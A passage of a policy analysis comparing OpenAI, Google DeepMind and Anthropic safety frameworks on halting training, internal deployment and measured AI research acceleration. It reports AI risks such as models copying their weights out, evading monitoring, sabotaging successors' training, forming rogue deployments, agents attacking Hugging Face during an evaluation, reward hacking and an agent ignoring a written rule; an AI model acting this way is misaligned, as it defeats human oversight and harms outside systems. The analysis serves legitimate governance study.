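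Version 2 also changed some of the thresholds. In cybersecurity, the beta's critical level required exploits across "all software projects". Version 2 requires them only in many well-defended systems, so a model can now become Critical sooner. The threshold for automated research became harder to reach. Under the beta, a model would have been critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. A single improvement of that size would fall well short of version 2's threshold.

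The beta's critical level for autonomy also covered a model that could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, or survive and replicate elsewhere with little human instruction. Version 2 moves autonomous replication to its research categories, which do not trigger a halt. OpenAI considered the evidence about this danger too immature for a tracked category, but promised to create one if a model acquired the ability. Because the danger would arise during development, the different risks of training and release do not easily explain why OpenAI removed replication from the capabilities that trigger a halt.

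OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which it now handles through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasons for the change unconvincing.

### What OpenAI requires below Critical

At the High level, OpenAI requires strong security in all three categories. For biological and chemical capabilities, it also requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For cybersecurity, it requires both of these, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model before large-scale internal deployment. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer, and security is the only specific safeguard required.

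OpenAI does not promise to stop training if High-level security is inadequate, whereas Anthropic did make that promise for ASL-3. Anthropic's old training condition was firmer in that respect, although OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level covers dangers other than theft.

OpenAI's account of the risks partly supports setting a higher threshold for training than for release. OpenAI fears that a model with Critical cyber abilities could hack the company's infrastructure, and that self-improving models could create new risks faster than its staff could detect them. People inside and outside the company would be in danger even if OpenAI had no plans to sell the model. At the High level in biology, the main worry is that novices will use the model to make known weapons, which is much less likely while only employees have access to it.

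Cybersecurity fits this explanation less well. OpenAI warned that a High model that could also act on its own for long periods might evade the company's monitoring and containment, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. This could happen during training or testing, but the only specific safeguard against misalignment at this level applies to large-scale internal deployment.

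### One model under both versions

Suppose OpenAI is training a hypothetical model called Kestrel. It becomes good enough at cyberattacks to count as high-risk under both versions, and later as critical.

| Stage | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel reaches High | OpenAI needs hardened security, and cannot release Kestrel until mitigations bring its score down to medium. It may continue training. | OpenAI needs High-level security, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It may continue training. |
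| OpenAI forecasts that Kestrel will reach Critical in six months | OpenAI must not train Kestrel up to critical until mitigations can keep its score at high or below. | OpenAI must put additional safeguards in place during development, but has not specified them. |
| Kestrel reaches Critical | OpenAI may continue training if mitigations keep the score at high, but cannot release Kestrel until they bring it down to medium. | OpenAI must halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards. It may then train and release Kestrel if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks at each stage. |

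The forecast resembles an example in the beta, in which a new prompting technique shows that a model will reach the critical level when it finishes training, within six months. OpenAI stops training the model, arranges mitigations, and asks an outside party to confirm that they work before training takes the model to critical.

The beta explicitly allowed more risk in training than in release. OpenAI could train a model further if it scored high or below, but could release it only if it scored medium or below. Version 2 requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk in both cases, but for training the requirement applies only once a model reaches Critical. If Kestrel's filters failed while it was at High, OpenAI could keep training it as long as it stayed below Critical.

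Once Kestrel crossed the higher threshold, version 2 would at first be stricter than the beta. OpenAI would have to stop development because version 2, as published, sets no Critical standard for it to meet, whereas the beta would have let it continue without a break if it had prepared mitigations in advance. But OpenAI would write the Critical standard itself, and the framework doesn't require that standard to satisfy anyone outside the company.

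### Who recommends and who decides

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence about a model and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The same person makes the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can act without waiting for the group. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The arrangements in the beta were similar, except that OpenAI planned monthly reports to the board.

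Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group can respond to a proposed deployment by recommending that it go ahead, asking for more tests of the safeguards, or finding them inadequate and suggesting changes. The group tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI describes no similar procedure for ending a halt in training. Presumably the group would advise and the chief executive would decide, but OpenAI doesn't specify when they must do so or require a document.

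In the beta, the advisory group considered a pause in deployment or development a last resort that might still be necessary. Both versions leave the choice to people who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. The board can overrule them, which offers some protection if it learns of a decision in time.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Version 2 lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer creates a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to show that they are.

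OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the clause as a response to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one. OpenAI could therefore in principle invoke the clause over a model that no customer had seen, though it would be difficult to rigorously confirm what safeguards another company used in private.

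The clause covers the safeguards required in a whole area of capability, so it might relax the training condition as well as the release condition. The argument from marginal risk is much weaker for training. If a rival already sells a model that helps people hack, OpenAI's version may add little to the danger. But if a rival has lost control of a self-improving model, that doesn't make OpenAI's own model easier to control.

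OpenAI's conditions compare fairly well with those of the similar exception in Anthropic's version 2.2. They do not include lobbying the government, but OpenAI promises to remain safer than the rival that caused the change, which would prevent it from copying the least careful developer.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly, through its normal deployment review. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The conditions of the competitor clause do not apply here, so the group could conclude that a model adds little risk and recommend its release without announcing that OpenAI had lowered its requirements.

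### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document applies alongside version 2.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. In cybersecurity and biology, the top tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold. The framework also covers smaller disasters than version 2 does, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

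OpenAI applies one test to the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use, and may deploy it. If the risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures, but it does not say it will stop training, and it requires no halt at the top tier.

The single test suggests that release and training depend on the same judgement, but the document explicitly states a consequence of failing it only for release. Its processes apply mainly to models that OpenAI has already deployed externally, and to some internal models that might evade oversight. The halt in version 2 remains the clearer restriction on a model still in training.

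### How OpenAI is redrawing the line

In August 2026, OpenAI began to describe broader conditions on training. Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve, and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment".

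OpenAI also announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Some of its new rules applied to models below Critical. For example, it required monitoring of any RL run with tools if the model was at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had not designated Critical. Version 2 did not explicitly require OpenAI to guard against misalignment while training a model below Critical.

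In September OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, the most dangerous kind, "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI added that the decision must also depend on informed democratic choices. Under Version 2, by contrast, the company makes this decision itself and may resume development once its own safeguards are sufficient.

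On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run", whether or not the model has reached a threshold. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a model harder to analyse with the rigour usual in aviation or nuclear power.

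The proposal would require a developer to make the case for safety before continuing training, whereas version 2 lets OpenAI train a model until there is evidence that it has become Critical. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only RL, and not internal or external deployment. A company could therefore follow them and still begin pretraining a larger model without such documentation. OpenAI wrote that the documentation "should be required", but it was still working on a framework to formalize these practices.

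By 18 November OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Version 2 has no such general review before employees start using a model. The 2026 document makes internal deployment a separate decision, whereas the beta mentioned only development and release.

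Further training can happen entirely within the research stage, so a review between stages would not necessarily interrupt it. During that stage, OpenAI relies on requiring evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and on its own judgement that the safeguards are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such judgements and that the board's committee may oversee them. By contrast, Version 2 makes the group responsible for assessing the safeguards for each covered deployment. In the newer description, OpenAI therefore promises less outside scrutiny of the team that wants to proceed.

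At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide conditions on training. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued that common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind, and cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September.

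OpenAI favours setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company left open how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable through reinforcement learning without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone, and the other tests would have to detect the change.

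## Google DeepMind: security measures and deployment measures

Google applies the Frontier Safety Framework to its Gemini models. Google DeepMind lists four versions: 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, and it appears to remain in force in December.

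Like Anthropic's earlier policy, the framework distinguishes release from training by the kind of safeguard each requires. Google requires safeguards against misuse only before release, but it requires security for the model weights before both release and further training. Google can meet the security requirement in several ways, and the framework no longer mentions pausing development.

### Critical Capability Levels

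A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is Google's name for a capability threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each CCL at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so, assuming it has no safeguards. ML R&D stands for machine learning research and development.

| CCL | What the model can do | Recommended security |
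|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm from such weapons, on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Do the same for high-impact cyberattacks | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
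| ML R&D acceleration 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and has already done so | Level 3 |
| ML R&D automation 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

For the misuse CCLs, Google compares what people could do with the model to what they could do without any generative AI. Unlike OpenAI, it gives no figure for "severe" harm.

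Google sets an alert threshold just below each CCL. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the CCL before Google next tests it fully. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but less than severe. One covers CBRN weapons. Another covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level if Google cannot rule out that the model, without further safeguards, would significantly undermine human control.

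### The safeguards attached to them

Security mitigations protect a model's weights from theft and tampering. Google grades them on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Google added level 2+, which supplements RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It may include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff ready to respond to an intrusion at any hour. Level 3 may add controls that stop anyone from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further.

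In version 3.1, Google raised the security level for all three misuse CCLs to 2+, partly because of the threat from insiders. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard a year earlier so that it no longer covered threats from the insiders with the best access to its weights.

For CBRN weapons, Google justifies stopping at security level 2+ by arguing that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. Like Anthropic's argument about insiders, this works only if the thief does not publish the weights, and Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but considers higher security unwarranted because it would hinder innovation and defenders can adapt.

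Deployment mitigations are meant to stop people from misusing a model and to stop the model from acting on its own against its developers' intentions. To prevent misuse, Google can verify users, watch for jailbreaks, close accounts and train the model to refuse harmful requests. To prevent misaligned behaviour, it can limit the model's access, monitor its actions and train it to behave better.

### CBRN uplift 1, from warning to decision

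Before Google first deploys a new Gemini model externally, it must assess whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help amateurs make a biological weapon. Testers run what Google calls early warning evaluations, based on particular attack scenarios. They try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that someone might later use with it.

If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the CCL, consulting outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on the safeguards described above. If Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it is sensible if the tests were too easy, but it also lets Google postpone the next warning.

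Google reached roughly this stage in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching CBRN uplift 1 for biological information. Google added safeguards in response.

For a model that has reached the CCL, Google must test its safeguards against misuse and assess the remaining risk. It considers how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how widely it will offer the model, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. It must also write a safety case. Google can deploy the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. That body may also let a small number of trusted testers use the model before the full capability assessment, if it finds the risk of doing so acceptable.

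Google states that its deployment mitigations for misuse are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Further training does require security at level 2+ or another level that Google considers adequate. If the filters kept failing, Google could therefore train a stronger model while withholding the current one, as Anthropic could have done under version 2.2 of its policy.

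Google also does not set a point during training when it must make this decision. The full assessment is due before the first external deployment. For later versions of a model, Google checks for large gains in ability after a post-training run and repeats the full assessment if those gains could undermine its earlier conclusions. Otherwise it tests "as appropriate" during development. A new model could therefore cross a CCL and finish pretraining before any full assessment was due.

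### ML R&D automation 1, from warning to decision

This threshold concerns a model that could do the whole job of a research team. "Any team" could mean every team at Google that improves AI capabilities, or at least one of them, and a model could probably do one team's job well before it could do every team's. The threshold's cost condition makes it harder to reach than Anthropic's in one respect, because Anthropic allows up to five times the cost.

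Google uses both tests and its own rate of progress to judge whether a model is close to a capability threshold. Attackers may work harder to draw a dangerous ability out of a model than Google's testers did, so tests for misuse have to be conservative. Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to automate AI research, so its own experience should be a good guide there. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

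The lower research threshold, acceleration 1, covers a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so Google can establish that a model has reached it only after the acceleration has happened. By then, a successor may already be in training. The alert threshold could give an earlier warning, but Google would have to act on a forecast.

Once a model reaches automation 1, Google must assess its safeguards against misaligned behaviour as well as misuse, and write a safety case. The same unnamed governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before external deployment or high-risk internal deployment, such as using the model to automate AI research. This limits further training indirectly, because Google could not use the model to automate the development of its successor until it had approved the safeguards. Human researchers could continue to train the model in the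 meantime.

For further training, Google again requires only security measures, and it recommends level 4. It notes that these measures also guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company. That addresses one danger during training, but a model might also deceive its testers, or use its tools to attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face during an evaluation.

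Google does more than its framework requires for further training. Mowshowitz reports that it scans its training environments for weaknesses and strengthens them, and monitors what its models do. In the framework, Google promises in general terms to apply safeguards during training, but it sets no standard that those safeguards must meet before training may continue.

### When the safeguards are not ready

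In version 3.1, Google neither requires a halt to training nor lists one as an option. It sets out when a model's risk is acceptable for "further development or deployment", which implies that both should wait if the risk is not acceptable. For external deployment, Google explicitly requires a favourable review first. It names no reviewer for further training and does not specify what happens if security is inadequate.

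The question would also arise only if Google judged its own security inadequate, and Google has left itself several ways to avoid that conclusion. It can meet the recommended security level, or decide that a lower level is adequate, for instance because models with similar capabilities are protected at that level. It can even decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, in which case securing them would serve little purpose.

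The framework provides for one response to a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. If a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with governments. Google DeepMind (2025) announced this aim with version 2.0. A warning could prompt a government to intervene, but Google would not have to stop training while waiting for the government to respond.

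In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google said that if a model reached the warning stage before its safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Google could therefore choose better tests instead of a pause, but either way it had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. Version 3.1 is weaker on timing, since Google now promises only "where appropriate" to apply safeguards before a model reaches a CCL.

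Under the old edition, Google also aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would therefore have checked models during training whether or not it planned to release them. Version 3.1 sets no such intervals, but it is clearer about security. The old edition described five security levels, numbered 0 to 4, but Google had not decided which level each CCL required, so outsiders could not have told whether its security was "appropriate". Version 3.1 recommends a level for each CCL.

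The framework's list of dangers also changed. Version 1.0 had an autonomy CCL for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Version 2.0 added models that deceive their developers, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. By version 3.0, Google no longer listed autonomy as a separate area of risk.

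By September 2025, Google had dropped the option of a hold from its rules on response plans and acceptable risk. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) instead described conditions under which the company would accept a model's risk. It introduced them with "if, for example", so Google could also accept a model on other grounds. Version 3.1 removed those words, which made the conditions somewhat firmer, but it did not restore the hold. Google can still pause training, as it could in 2024, but outsiders can no longer cite a passage in which it said that it might.

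Google describes its internal governance in a single paragraph. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a process for escalating concerns, but names no officer or committee that makes the decisions. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new edition an improvement overall, particularly for its tracked levels and stronger security, but finds the governance section thin and criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

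### How other developers affect Google's requirements

Other developers' conduct can affect Google's ordinary judgements about both security and deployment measures. Google has no separate clause that lets it lower its requirements when a rival behaves badly.

Before a release, Google may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same misuse threshold with weaker safeguards. If one has, Google may conclude that its own model would add little risk. Google does not list this consideration for the ML R&D thresholds. The difference is reasonable, because the argument that a model adds little risk is much weaker when the danger is that a company loses control of its own model.

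Google applies marginal risk more widely when it sets security levels. It may lower the recommended level for any CCL if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection. Thieves might have little reason to steal Google's model if they could get a similar one elsewhere. This reasoning does not cover a model that copies its own weights out of the company, a danger that Google expects security to prevent.

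Security is Google's only specific condition for further training, so weaker protection elsewhere could relax that entire condition. Google can also treat its security as adequate if it matches that of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles", but it does not specify whether these must be its own models. If competitors' models count, Google could continue training with security no better than theirs.

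For automation 1, Google recommends level 4 even though it may substantially hinder innovation, but insists that the whole field must adopt it. Google believes its recommendations will have limited social value if only some developers follow them. Anthropic used a similar collective-action argument to justify replacing its fixed conditions. Google has kept its recommendations, but it has not promised to meet level 4 if others do not.

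Google also places fewer checks on such arguments than OpenAI and Anthropic do. It promises neither the public acknowledgement in OpenAI's competitor clause nor the special vote Anthropic promises when marginal risk plays a major role. This somewhat supports the commercial reading, although Google takes competitors' conduct into account in its release decisions as well as in training.

### The three frameworks compared

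The table covers the frameworks themselves, and leaves out the further conditions on training that OpenAI has described in blog posts since August 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must precede release? | A judgement that benefits justify risks | Sufficient safeguards from High upwards | Acceptable remaining risk, a safety case at a CCL, and adequate security |
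| What must precede further training? | The same judgement, with no fixed checkpoint | At Critical, a defined standard and sufficient safeguards | At a CCL, security at the recommended level or otherwise judged adequate |
| Is a halt mandatory? | Only in two competitive situations | Yes, at Critical | No |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse | An unnamed governance function for release; nobody specified for training |
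| Does competitors' conduct matter? | Yes, it determines when Anthropic promises to delay | Yes, it can lower requirements, with public notice | Yes, it can lower safeguards, with no notice required |

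## Internal use: the decision between training and release

A developer that withholds a model from the public must still decide whether its own staff and automated systems may use it. Withholding the model stops customers from misusing it, but doesn't remove the dangers that arise inside the company if staff use it to write code and help train its successor.

### What a withheld model can still do

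One of these dangers is sabotage. Anthropic describes, in its current policy, misaligned models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive systems. For now, it expects such models to be mostly inside large AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. A model used only inside the company could therefore affect models that are later released.

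In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judges that misalignment it knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts, is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of a model than through its own, presumably because customers cannot give the model access to Anthropic's training systems. If so, a developer worried about sabotage should be at least as strict about internal use as about release.

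Between March and June 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents used inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. This finding is modest because it is limited to a plausible risk of a minimal deployment, but that risk would exist even if the companies released nothing.

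Internal use can also reduce the time available to prepare safeguards. If a withheld model doubles the pace of research, a threshold that was a year away is now six months away, and the safeguards for it have to be ready by then.

### What each framework requires

The three frameworks treat internal deployment quite differently. The table covers only models that a developer uses itself and has not released.

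| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which internal models? | Those that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports | Models at High or Critical | Chiefly models at ML R&D automation 1, in high-risk uses |
| What must come first? | An internal review, with no fixed standard | At High, strong security, and in cybersecurity also safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use; at Critical, sufficient safeguards during development | A safety case, and a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable |
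| What does the developer publish afterwards? | An analysis within 30 days of finding the greater risk, and coverage in the next Risk Report | Apparently nothing by a set date | Apparently nothing by a set date |

Anthropic's rules are mostly about disclosure. Under section 3.1 of its policy, a Risk Report must cover at least every internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For other unreleased models, Anthropic decides whether the risks are significantly greater than those it has already reported, counting only risks from misalignment and automated research. An unreleased model that was unusually good at designing biological weapons would therefore not qualify on that ground, even though an employee might misuse it.

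Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers ensure that even malicious insiders with the fullest access, including the chief executive, get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. But this is only one of its recommendations for the industry.

The August Risk Report has a section on a review process before internal deployment, and the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions. The policy does not specify what would cause a model to fail the review. It relies more on reviewing decisions afterward. If Anthropic starts using a covered model between two reports, it must later explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still appears reasonable.

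The 30 days run from the day Anthropic determines that a model poses greater risks, which may be well after staff start using it. If engineers start using a model on 1 September and Anthropic determines this on 1 October, it could publish its analysis as late as 31 October, after two months of use.

OpenAI asks for more safeguards before internal use in cybersecurity, but few for the models that most affect the pace of research. At the High level for self-improvement, the only specific safeguard in version 2 of its framework is security against theft, which neither slows research nor detects sabotage. The three-stage process that OpenAI described in November adds a general safety review before internal deployment.

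Of the three, only Google requires a safety case before some internal uses, so its condition is the strictest on paper. But it takes effect late, because AI could speed up research considerably by assisting people long before a model reached automation 1.

Anthropic's approach depends most on the company's own judgement of its models, and METR has checked that judgement twice. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the part on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its model, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

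The second check concerned the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", without indicating how close the estimate was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, while adding that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

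### How much internal use speeds up research

In September 2026, Anthropic published one measure, an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so any tendency to overrate a model's contribution could affect the result. The index also measures only who does the work, so Claude could lead a quarter of the research and still add little to its pace if the remaining work limited progress.

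METR tried to measure the pace itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

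The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

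The result depends a good deal on the analysis method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

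Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes further limits that METR named. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low for the future if automating more of the research speeds it up again.

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its training compute at a faster rate. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

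In informal polls, the same staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. For example, if AI did half of a project 12 times faster but left the other half unchanged, perhaps because researchers were waiting for experiments to finish, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster.

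The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, so anyone who looked only at the released models would have seen less of the acceleration.

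This evidence may be compatible with the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. The card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also had later data, and its figures are consistent with a doubled pace that is only partly due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), less than a doubling.

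The September finding was soon out of date as a statement of Anthropic's overall position. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Zinner notes that Anthropic's first amended prospectus had warned that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and on 10 November the company announced that it had met it.

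Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

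The evidence comes from a single company, and the share due to AI is a guess by people who saw non-public data. The evidence is still enough to justify treating internal use as a separate decision. Even at the low figure of 1.3, Anthropic would be making as much progress in a year as it previously made in more than fifteen months, and withholding its newest models from customers would not have prevented this.

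### The 14-day waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a rule on this kind of internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to help develop later models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the company might lengthen the wait. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

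The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. Amodei does not think AI can yet create its successors without people, but he believes it may be able to soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports his argument that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

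At present the rule probably slows research very little, because staff can keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model arrived every six weeks, roughly the recent interval between Anthropic's internal models, and each made research 10 per cent faster than the last, using the older model for the first 14 days would reduce progress in each cycle by about 3 per cent. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, the loss would be about 17 per cent. The rule therefore slows research more as the jumps between models get larger, which is when slowing it would be most useful.

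The rule also limits how quickly models can help build their successors. If every model has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year, even if training takes no time. This would stop a chain of models from improving one another within days, but it would have little effect on Anthropic's current pace, which is far slower than the limit.

Two weeks also gives staff time to study a model before it influences its successors. But Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model, so capabilities research with the model could begin before anyone outside the company had read about it.

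The rule protects less against sabotage. Staff may use the new model for safety research from the first day, and a misaligned model could do serious damage there by distorting the evidence about itself or its successors. The exemption is reasonable, because a ban on all research would deprive safety teams of their best tool. But it means Anthropic still needs its other protections, such as monitoring and code review, during the wait. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Such a delay could reduce the danger of sabotage more directly, because it limits what the model can access.

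### Safety work or capabilities work?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities research and exempt safety work, without outside oversight. Its author works with AI coding agents every day. After one agent twice ignored a written rule in capital letters, the author concluded that a written rule is only a request unless software enforces it. On this view, the waiting period is the same kind of written rule, applied to a whole company.

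Some tasks are hard to classify even in good faith. Suppose a new model finds flaws that let models earn rewards by cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning. Fixing the flaws makes later models more honest but also more capable, because they then have to learn the task. An engineer could reasonably call this safety work, and a manager could reasonably use the same label to justify starting early on the next model.

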